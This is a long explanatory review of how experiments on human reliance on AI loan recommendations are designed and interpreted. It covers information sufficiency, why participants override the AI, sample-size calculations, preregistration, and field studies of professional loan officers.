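A researcher who calls participants biased has to assume that they could have known better. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, propose testing this assumption by asking whether a rational person who took in everything the experiment provided could have worked out the best decision. Participants need to know their options, the possible outcomes and the payoff for each combination. They also need enough information to work out the probability of each outcome given what they see on the screen.

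Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. The test applied to 39 of them, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information, seven in every condition and three in some. Another four reported too little detail to tell. Only seven of the 39 judged participants by the same rule that determined their pay. Practice may have improved since 2021, but claims of "over-reliance" in the older literature warrant caution.

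A typical experiment with an opaque loan model fails this test. Suppose participants see "High risk: reject", earn 10 cents per correct decision, and have read that the AI is 85% accurate. That description fits both of these lenders:

| Per 100 borrowers | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 20 | 5 |
| AI recommends rejecting | 25 | 18 |
| Would default, among those the AI would reject | 15 (60%) | 4 (22%) |
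| AI's accuracy | 85% | 85% |

Unless the file suggests otherwise, participants should accept a recommendation to reject at lender A and override it at lender B, but they don't know which lender they are working for. A researcher who uses lender B's loans and reports that participants over-rely on the AI is blaming them for not knowing the default rate.

Adding two sentences to the instructions would fix this: "The AI recommends rejecting 18 of every 100 applicants. Four of those 18 would default." The model would stay opaque, because participants can't infer its reasons from its track record. The figures have to match the loans participants see. For example, the accuracy Cau and Spano stated was well above the AI's accuracy on their test loans. Hullman and colleagues found that when information seemed sufficient but turned out to be wrong, this kind of mismatch was the most common reason.

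Chan's main experiment does better on probabilities because participants could read the two borrowers' default risks directly. Under neutral pay, however, every decision pays the same, so nobody can make a financial mistake. Under lender-aligned pay, participants who believed the stated risks could see that funding only the low-risk borrower paid best. Hullman and colleagues would still exclude a study in which everyone makes one decision from identical information, because participants have no variation in the evidence to respond to. This stricter test applies only to claims that people decided badly, so it matters little for Chan's main conclusions, which rest on comparing the experiment's arms.

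If an experiment passes the test, the researcher can look for where participants lost money. Hullman and colleagues distinguish four sources of loss, with these equivalents in a loan task:

- Prior loss: the participant starts out thinking that half of all applicants default.
- Receiver loss: the participant misreads a 25% risk as 75%.
- Updating loss: the participant reads everything correctly but gives the AI's flag too much or too little weight.
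- Optimisation loss: the participant puts the chance of repayment at 60%, needs 80% to break even, and approves the loan anyway.

Misunderstanding the task can contribute to all four.

Hullman and colleagues defend giving participants default rates, even though real loan officers don't get such tidy figures and the task may seem artificial as a result. They argue that withholding the rates doesn't give participants a real loan officer's goals and knowledge. Participants instead make different guesses about the missing information, and the researcher can't tell a bad decision from an unlucky guess.

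### Five reasons for the same override

Suppose a participant approves a borrower whom the AI would reject and who should be rejected under the break-even rule. The participant could have at least five different reasons for doing so.

| Reason | Added measure | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelief: "The AI has overstated the risk" | A paid question about the chance of repayment | The stated chance is above the break-even |
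| Fairness: "The AI shouldn't use race" | Random assignment to explanations with and without the penalty for race | Overrides rise but stated chances of repayment don't |
| Generosity: "She needs the money more than the bank does" | Random assignment to a real applicant or a past loan | Overrides are more common when someone will receive the money |
| Confusion: "The AI makes the final decision anyway" | Comprehension questions before random assignment, and a repeated loan | Overrides are concentrated among people who answered wrongly or changed their decision on the repeated loan |
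| Pleasing the researcher: "They want to see whether I'll stand up to the AI" | Random hints about what the researcher expects | Overrides follow the hint |

These measures explain differences between groups much better than individual decisions. For example, someone who approves a loan despite giving it a 10% chance of repayment could be generous, outraged or careless.

Chan tested fairness well by randomising whether explanations revealed the penalty for non-White and female borrowers. Generosity is unlikely to explain why revealing the penalty raised overrides, since the second borrower was equally poor in every version. But generosity could easily explain many of the overrides among people who never learned of the penalty. About 18% of them overrode the AI, by the earlier estimate. The arm with phone numbers would help test this, because a generous participant would fund both borrowers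 there too.

Comparing real applicants with past loans isn't a perfect test of generosity, because people may also take real loans more seriously. Researchers could instead keep the borrower real and vary who bears the loss, for example the lender or a charity. Participants who override the AI out of carelessness should do so equally often in both cases, while those who override it out of generosity should do so less often when a charity would bear the loss.

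Participants' wish to please the researcher is a particular problem when explanations mention race. A participant who reads that the AI marked someone down for being Black can easily guess that the study is about discrimination, and may override the AI because that seems the decent answer. To measure this, the researcher can tell one group "We expect most people to fund both borrowers" and another "We expect most people to fund one". If these blunt hints moved the override rate by only 2 points in each direction, a subtle cue in the explanation would be unlikely to account for Chan's 7.4-point effect. If they moved it by 10, the effect would be in doubt. The norm against deception rules out false hints, so a researcher with no definite expectation would need other wording.

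### Asking participants what they believe

If the break-even chance of repayment is 80% and the participant cares only about money, a decision to approve shows only that they put the chance above 80%, which could mean 81% or 99%. Asking participants for the probability gives more information from each loan. If a scoring rule rewards honest answers, the researcher can also work out which decision the stated belief implies under any other pay rule.

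The order of the questions matters. If the belief question comes first, it may lead people to think in probabilities and so change their loan decision. If it comes afterwards, someone who has just approved a borrower may state a higher chance of repayment to justify the approval. The researcher can randomise the order and check whether the answers differ, or ask only some participants for their beliefs and check whether the rest override the AI at the same rate.

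Paying participants for both their decision on a loan and their estimate of the chance of repayment also lets them hedge. A cautious participant who approves the loan can understate that chance, so that the estimate pays well if the borrower defaults, when the decision pays badly. Paying for only one of the two answers, chosen at random, removes this opportunity.

Even good data on participants' beliefs won't always explain their decisions. One of the experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalysed in 2024 asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested, both as a probability and as a yes or no. No fixed rule connected the two answers, and people did better on the probability question. So a participant who approves a loan after stating a chance of repayment below the break-even may be acting out of fairness or generosity, or may just be inconsistent. To estimate how much inconsistency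 to expect, researchers can include loans that offer no plausible motive for fairness or generosity, such as past loans without names or demographics.

Paid questions can also help explain a discrimination loss. Participants may switch on the wrong loans because they misjudge the AI or because they misjudge themselves. After the last loan, the researcher can ask participants how many loans the AI got right and how many of their own first answers were right, and pay a bonus for each accurate count. A participant who got six out of ten right but thinks they got nine needs different help from one who thinks the AI is never wrong.

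### How many participants

Suppose a researcher expects an explanation to raise the override rate from 45% to 53%, with one decision per participant. An experiment has 80% power if it would produce a statistically significant result in 80% of attempts when the effect is real and of the expected size. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of participants needed in each arm is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

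where p₁ and p₂ are the two override rates. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the significance level and the power. With 45% and 53%, n is about 610 per arm, or 1,220 in total. Because the difference is squared, an effect half as large needs about four times as many people.

Many of the interesting questions concern interactions, which are differences between differences. For example, Chan uses phone numbers to test whether lender-aligned pay reduces interest in explanations more when the borrowers differ in race and gender than when they differ only in phone numbers. The answer depends on four groups, each with its own chance variation. Detecting an interaction of 8 points with 80% power takes about 1,220 people per group, or nearly 4,900 in total, which is four times the total needed to detect a simple difference of the same size.

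Chan recruited 2,512 people, according to Rand. If he had divided them equally among the four cells, and the 8.8-point effect of pay had vanished with phone numbers, he would have had only about a 60% chance of finding a significant interaction. His real chance was probably lower, since some participants had no choice about seeing the explanation. He may well have found that pay had a significant effect with demographics but not with phone numbers. That is weaker evidence that the effects differ than it sounds, because two nearly equal effects can fall on either side of the significance threshold. A paper should report the interaction with its margin of error.

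Having each participant judge several loans reduces the number of people needed, but by less than one might hope. Someone who overrides the AI on one loan is more likely to do so on the next, so 20 decisions by one person contain less information than single decisions by 20 people. If ρ is the correlation between two decisions by the same person, m decisions are worth

m / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

independent ones. With 20 loans and a correlation of 0.2, that is about 4.2, and the researcher needs about 146 people per arm instead of 610. An analysis that treated all 20 decisions as independent would suggest 31, and would greatly overstate its own certainty.

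These figures are for the override rate over all loans. Over-reliance can be measured only on loans where the AI is wrong, and RSR only on those of them where the participant's first answer was right. A researcher interested mainly in either measure should calculate the sample size for the smaller set of decisions it uses.

### Registering the analysis in advance

Testing six measures of reliance instead of one makes a false positive more likely. If the measures were independent and the treatment did nothing, at least one would be significant at the 5% level in about 26% of experiments. The measures overlap, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%. Other choices, such as whether to count wrong approvals and wrong rejections together, raise it further.

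Registration helps only if it is specific, and "We will measure reliance" could refer to any of the six measures. A useful registration specifies one primary measure with its numerator and denominator, the loans on which the AI is wrong, the exclusion rules, and how the analysis will account for several decisions by the same person. Hullman and colleagues also recommend simulating the experiment beforehand. At a minimum, the experiment should have enough power to distinguish a rational person who uses the information on the screen from one who ignores it. If even these two can't be distinguished in the simulation, researchers won't learn much about ordinary participants from the real data.

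Researchers may reasonably change a registration before collecting data, and a public registry keeps the old versions so readers can see the changes. In the March 2025 version, Chan planned to start on 18 March and expected to finish within four days. By September, he had moved the start to 3 September and the end to 6 December, and had redesigned the loan decision. He listed overrides only as a secondary outcome, so the finding that explanations changed people's decisions is less clearly the result of a planned test than the finding that people avoided explanations when their bonus depended on repayment.

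## From online participants to loan officers

Most people in the experiments described so far, including Chan's, took part online for pay and did not lend money for a living. A loan officer has training, reviews similar applications every day, can question the borrower, and may have to defend a bad loan to a manager months later. Any of these differences could change how often a person overrides an AI. Several researchers have studied professionals, but none gave professionals and online participants the same loans, advice and pay, so comparisons between the two groups are rough.

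### Bankers choosing between two borrowers

The largest of these experiments comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and is reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. The 705 in banking chose whom to lend to, and the 706 in human resources chose whom to hire.

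The borrowers were 528 members of the public who had played a trust game a few months earlier. Each received a loan of 100 experimental units, worth about €4.30, and invested it in a project that returned 300. They could then send the lender any amount from 0 to 300, and sent back 108 on average. The same people also added up numbers for five minutes, which gave the human-resources professionals a measure of performance to hire for.

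The researchers fitted two kinds of AI model to these results. The "fair" model used age, education, income and an interview score, which came from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The "generic" model also used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Before seeing any applicants, the professionals stated how much each characteristic mattered to them and which type of applicant they preferred. They then made 12 choices, each between two applicants, either alone (460 people), with the fair AI (474) or with the generic AI (477). Users of the generic AI read in the instructions that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, while users of the fair AI read that relying on it would not. Bankers received what one of their chosen borrowers had sent back in the trust game.

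Participants chose the applicant with the better overall grade only about 55% of the time, even when the gap in grades was large. Choosing at random would have given 50%. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one, despite the warning. Most would have earned significantly more by accepting every recommendation, and participants who had an AI earned no more than those who worked alone.

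The bankers earned €4.40 on average, while the average borrower had sent back about €4.60. If the pairs were representative of all 528 borrowers, the bankers did no better than if they had picked at random. This is weak evidence of poor judgment, because professional lenders know about contracts, collateral and cash flow, none of which helps to predict how generous a stranger will be in a game. The stakes were also low. When two borrowers differed by 50 units, choosing the better one earned a banker about €2.15 more if that pair determined the payment, or 18 cents more on average over the 12 pairs.

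Participants also had little way of knowing how accurate the AI was. The instructions, as the paper describes them, listed the characteristics each AI used but not how often it was right. The researchers had fitted the models to the same people who later appeared as applicants, so the advice was probably better than it would have been for new applicants. A professional had good reason to doubt that an AI could predict generosity from age and income, even though that doubt cost money in this experiment.

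Even this weak influence changed who got chosen. Participants without an AI slightly favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men. A small influence can reverse a preference that is also small. If people choose the woman 52% of the time and the AI lowers that by five percentage points, most choices go to men, even though hardly anyone is following the AI closely. The generic AI also led participants to discriminate against Italian applicants, and the fair AI did not remove the nationality bias.

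The participants' own preferences affected their choices equally in all three arms. A common worry about human oversight is that people will use even a fair AI selectively, as cover for what they already wanted to do. Preferences did lead people to override the fair AI, but they influenced people who had no AI just as much.

The experiment can't show how hiding the reasons affects reliance, because everyone who received a recommendation also saw reasons for it. Participants with either AI saw a grade of pluses and minuses beside each characteristic, which the researchers calculated with LIME, and a table of the AI's preferences laid out like the table of their own. Reliance may have been low because the reasons gave people something to disagree with, particularly just after they had stated their own preferences, or it may have been just as low without the reasons. A group that saw only the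 overall grades would have helped to settle this.

Gaudeul and colleagues also interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment. They were more willing to use AI to analyse data than to guide decisions, and least willing to let it judge soft information such as an interview. They saw themselves as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, likewise reports that professionals often put company interests before fairness. Thirteen interviews are too few to show how common these attitudes are, but they suggest that a bank's instructions, which online participants do not have, may matter more than its employees' moral views.

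### Loan specialists and a simpler risk score

In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) used a task much closer to ordinary lending. They recruited 149 loan officers, underwriters and processors in the United States, who had an average of 12 years in the field. Participants judged 60 real applications to the lender Home Credit, for which the researchers knew whether the borrower had repaid on time. For each application, participants estimated the chance of timely repayment and then approved or denied the loan. They earned 10 cents per correct decision.

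The researchers compared five conditions. In one, specialists saw only the application. In another, they also saw the AI's score as a percentage. In the other three, they saw only whether the score was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%. The specialists never saw reasons for the score.

Reducing a score to "above 50%" or "below 50%" discards information, but it can still improve decisions if people give the AI too little weight. Suppose a specialist estimates a borrower's chance of repaying at 35% and averages that with the AI's score of 60%. She gets 47.5% and denies the loan. If she learns only that the score is above 50%, she might assume it is about 75%, get an average of 55%, and approve the loan. The simplification can also make decisions worse. If her own estimate is 20% and the AI's is 90%, she averages 55% and approves when she sees the exact score, but averages 47.5% and denies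 when she sees the simplified one. Whether decisions improve overall depends on which situation is more common.

Dreyfuss and Hoong derive that, under fairly mild conditions, the best threshold is close to the score at which someone who saw only the AI's score would switch from denying to approving. If every correct decision pays the same, that score is 50%. A lender whose loans break even at an 80% chance of repayment should set the threshold at 80%.

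In the experiment, specialists were 4 percentage points more accurate with the 50% threshold than with the exact score, and 6 points more accurate than without AI. They also decided about 7% faster. The 4-point gain closed 40% of the gap between specialists using the exact score and an ideal decision-maker, so that gap must have been about 10 points. The exact score made specialists only 2 points more accurate than they were without AI, so the ideal decision-maker was about 12 points more accurate than specialists working alone.

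The applications contained nothing useful that the AI had missed, so the ideal decision-maker would follow the AI, and the specialists lost accuracy by overriding it. Specialists who believed they had less insight than the AI were less accurate on their own but responded more to its advice. Those with fewer years in the industry also responded more. Men gained almost four times as much from AI assistance as women, although the sample had only about 60 men. These groups may differ in many other ways, so the comparisons don't prove that experience makes people override the AI. They do fit the idea that professionals act on knowledge they think they have, whether or not it improves their decisions.

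Dreyfuss and Hoong also point to a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which Prolific participants checked facts with an AI's help and did not benefit from a simplified score. Either professional experience or the task might explain the different results, so online results alone may be an unreliable basis for designing a loan screen.

### Hiding and showing the reasons in the field

Field experiments have made this comparison in real lending. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) had human evaluators and an algorithm assess loan applications together. The evaluators had either limited or rich information about the borrower, and either could or could not see the algorithm's rationale. Joint decisions were better than those made by people or the algorithm alone, and the size of the improvement varied across the four conditions.

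ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, a 2026 interview with Lu, says the loan officers were encouraged to evaluate the AI critically. But when asked how, Lu says the researchers varied whether evaluators could see the algorithm's main explanatory signals. Showing the signals did not substantially increase how often evaluators disagreed with the algorithm, but it made their overrides more selective and effective. Joint decisions wrongly rejected fewer borrowers without significantly increasing risky approvals. Acceptance rates alone would not have shown most of this benefit, as with the two groups in the previous section that both accepted 80% of recommendations.

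The evaluators' best clue was what Wang, Zhang and Lu call algorithm self-contradiction, where the factors behind a recommendation don't fit together. For instance, an algorithm might recommend rejection while highlighting a long job history and low debts. Such contradictions prompted evaluators to disagree and helped them do so when disagreement was warranted. Evaluators also disagreed more when their own reasoning differed from the algorithm's, but this didn't lead to better decisions.

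This result is more favourable to explanations than most of the online evidence, in which explanations tended to make people accept both good and bad advice. One plausible reason is that loan officers know what a borrower's features should imply, so they notice when an explanation makes no sense. This is conjecture because Wang, Zhang and Lu did not run the experiment with laypeople. Lu's account also gives only the direction of the effects, so it is unclear whether they were large enough to matter to a lender.

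In a two-stage field experiment with a large Asian microloan company, Lu and Zhang (2025) found that explanations helped only when evaluators also had a large volume of information. According to the abstract of *1 + 1 > 2?*, evaluators who had both made more accurate decisions and showed less gender bias, while those who had only one added nothing to the final outcome. An explanation that points to a borrower's irregular income is of little use to someone who can't see the bank statements. The two papers share two authors and vary the same two things, so they may not be independent evidence.

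Online loan tasks usually give participants six to eleven facts about each borrower. If Lu and Zhang are right, such experiments understate how much explanations can help a loan officer who has the borrower's full file.

### A lender that brought its loan officers back

*The Value of Man in AI Man* studies small-business lending at a Chinese company that let an AI decide every application from 2021 to mid-2023 and then gave the final decision back to people. The company's AI model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. The company then assigns the application to a loan officer at random. The officer meets the applicant online for about half an hour, makes the decision and must record the reasons for it.

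The researchers analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended rejecting 61% of them. The share of the AI's rejections that officers overrode can't be calculated from approved loans alone, and the company may not keep data on applicants it turns down. If officers and the AI agreed on rejecting 100 applicants for every 100 loans approved, officers overrode 61 of the AI's 161 rejections, or 38%. If they agreed on rejecting 500, officers overrode 61 of 561, or 11%. Officers reportedly seldom rejected anyone the AI would approve.

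The loan officers also changed the terms. Their average loan was about 162,000 yuan, compared with the AI's 127,000, and their average interest rate was 14.5% instead of 18.2%. Recording only a click on "accept" or "override" would leave out most of these changes. An officer who approves the same borrower as the AI but lends twice as much has followed only part of its recommendation.

The officers' decisions earned the company more than the AI's recommendations would have, by an average of 0.21% of the amount lent. They earned less on 43% of the loans. The comparison relies on an estimate. For loans the AI would have rejected, the researchers assumed the company would have lent the money to other borrowers at the average rate. Much of the difference in profit came from lending larger amounts, so the small average gain is weak evidence of better judgement.

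The variation between loans is more informative. The table converts some of the study's estimates into percentage points of the amount lent.

| Circumstance | Difference in the officer's contribution to profit |
|---|---|
| Officer's notes mention support from the borrower's family | +0.46 |
| Notes explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.44 |
| Officer is behind colleagues in number of approvals | −0.70 |
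| Officer and borrower come from the same place | −1.00 |
| Borrower also has loans from other institutions | −1.47 |
| Officer asks for information the AI has already processed | −0.48 |
| Officer decides during the busiest hours | −0.23 |

Officers did better when they learned something the AI didn't know. For example, one recorded that a borrower's son was willing to help with repayments. They did worse when they had a personal connection or a target to meet. A large screen in the meeting room showed everyone's progress on approvals in real time, a kind of pressure that online participants don't face.

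Random assignment makes the result on shared origins fairly convincing, since officers can't choose applicants who share theirs. Other estimates are harder to interpret. The researchers treat poor results on borrowers with several loans as a sign of algorithm aversion, because the AI should have an advantage on complicated files. But officers might respect the AI's advice and still handle such files badly. Officers who ask for documents the AI has already processed could distrust it, or they could simply be diligent.

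In July 2024, the company began to give equal weight to the number of loans officers approved and the default rate on their recent loans when evaluating them. Afterwards, notes on family support and business prospects were associated with larger gains, and shared origins did less harm. But what the researchers call algorithm aversion grew stronger, as did the effects of peer pressure and fatigue. The company also separated its loan and sales departments at about this time, so the new pay rule may not explain all of these changes.

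Two other studies disagree about the value of discretion. Costello, Down and Mehta ran a field experiment on trade credit, in which suppliers let customers pay later, and gave half the lenders more freedom to depart from a machine's recommendation. *The Value of Man in AI Man* reports a greater reduction in credit risk with that freedom, especially for private clients without social media accounts. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2020), in *Rise of the Machines*, compared loans underwritten by people with loans underwritten by machines, and found 6.8% fewer defaults among the machine-underwritten loans. The gap came mainly from complex loans and from those where the underwriter's interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's. People seem to improve lending decisions when they have extra information and worsen them when they have a reason to be lenient, but online experiments usually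 leave out both conditions.

### What review looks like inside a lender

Survey experiments give every participant the same job of correcting the AI if it is wrong. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a study from Berlin's Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society, found more varied roles in consumer lending. It used desk research, roundtable discussions and expert interviews to map the people and systems that contribute to a credit decision. It builds on work by the legal scholar Crootof, who lists nine roles for a person in an automated process, including correcting the system, helping others to use it, and taking responsibility for the result.

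Züger and colleagues add, from their own evidence, the role of handling special cases. If software decides routine applications and employees receive the unusual ones, employees see the applications on which the AI is least accurate. Suppose a bank lets an AI decide 900 routine applications, of which it gets 837 right (93%), and sends 100 unusual ones to an employee. The AI is right about only 63 of those 100, although it is right about 90% of all 1,000. An employee who overrides a third of its recommendations may be using it well, but the same override rate would be excessive on a random sample of all applications. A researcher imitating this job should select difficult files and tell participants how accurate the AI is on them.

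Loan decisions also involve several people. A board sets the policy, and a front-desk adviser applies it to a customer whose circumstances the board never considered. For the lender, a good decision must at least be profitable, unlikely to end in default, and legal. An adviser can therefore override the AI to comply with a rule, or accept its advice because policy requires it, without judging the borrower's risk.

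Some reviewers simply approve the system's output without assessing it. Züger and colleagues discuss a European Court of Justice ruling about Schufa, a German credit-scoring company. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The court held that a decision can count as solely automated even if a person is involved, when that person "draws strongly" on the automated result. A bank therefore can't avoid the restriction just by adding an employee who approves whatever the system recommends.

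A high rate of accepting the AI's advice doesn't prove that employees are rubber-stamping it. A bank could test for this by adding a few past applications with a planted error to reviewers' work and checking whether they notice. Züger and colleagues argue that a reviewer should not be liable without the means to influence the outcome. Time, training and access to the file would count as such means. An online participant with a comprehensible screen and no queue may have more of them than an employee.

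### Which differences would change reliance

The table sets out how some features of a lender's work might change reliance, compared with a typical online loan task.

| Feature of the work | Likely effect on reliance | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Information that the AI lacks | Lower | A randomised hiring experiment; profits at the Chinese lender |
| Confidence in one's own experience | Lower | Comparisons among US loan specialists |
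| Larger stakes | Unclear | Online experiments with opposite results |
| Targets for approving loans | Lower when the AI recommends rejection | Partly conjecture, from profits at the Chinese lender |
| Outcomes known only for approved loans | Higher for rejections, lower for approvals | Conjecture |
| Personal blame for a failed override | Higher | Conjecture |
| Long use of a very accurate AI | Higher | A theoretical model |

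The best evidence concerns private information. Chen and colleagues' hiring managers agreed with the AI less often once they had information it lacked. The Chinese officers' notes suggest that such information can also be profitable in practice. But Dreyfuss and Hoong's specialists overrode an AI that already had all the useful information, so professionals' lower reliance doesn't necessarily mean they know more.

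Feedback in lending is slow and one-sided. Suppose an AI recommends rejecting 20 of 100 applicants, 8 of whom would have repaid, and approving 80, 6 of whom default. An officer who accepts all of this advice eventually sees the six defaults but never learns that eight of the rejected applicants would have repaid. The AI appears too lenient, although more of its mistakes come from being too strict. Over time, the officer might come to trust its rejections and question its approvals. In an experiment with past loans, the researcher can reveal both kinds of mistake, so participants may learn something different. Some professionals interviewed by Gaudeul and colleagues complained that they couldn't judge their own performance or the AI's without feedback.

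Accountability could make loan officers more or less likely to follow the AI. If a loan goes bad, an officer who followed the AI can point to its recommendation, while one who overrode it has no such defence, which should encourage acceptance. But lenders may still be responsible for loans the software approved. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy many American mortgages from lenders, provide systems that assess whether a loan qualifies. Dreyfuss and Hoong note that a lender who sells them a non-compliant loan is liable even if the system recommended approval, which is a reason to check the recommendation. A favourable recommendation also makes the loan easier to resell, which is a reason to accept it. None of these studies randomly varied who would bear the blame, so the net effect on loan officers is unknown.

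Daily repetition may matter as much as accountability. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model in which a better AI gives people less reason to stay attentive, so they can make worse decisions with a very good algorithm than with a weaker one. A participant who judges 20 loans in half an hour has little time to become complacent, but an officer who has seen the AI get hundreds of files right may stop reading the files. The Chinese officers' changes were less profitable during the busiest hours, which is consistent with fatigue, but the study doesn't report whether they accepted more recommendations then.

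Many influences can raise or lower acceptance, so researchers shouldn't expect an acceptance rate from an online study to hold in a bank. The effect of hiding the reasons could still be the same in both settings. For example, if online participants accept 85% of recommendations without reasons and 90% with them, and loan officers accept 60% and 65%, hiding the reasons lowers acceptance by 5 percentage points in both groups.

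Testing this requires giving both groups the same task and randomly assigning people within each group to hidden or visible reasons. If each person makes one decision, detecting an 8-point difference between the groups in the effect of showing reasons takes about 1,220 people in each of the four cells, by the calculation in the previous section. Two of those cells are loan officers, so the study would need 2,440 of them, more than three times as many bankers as the Joint Research Centre recruited. If each person instead judges 20 loans, and decisions by the same person have a correlation of 0.2, about 590 loan officers would be enough.
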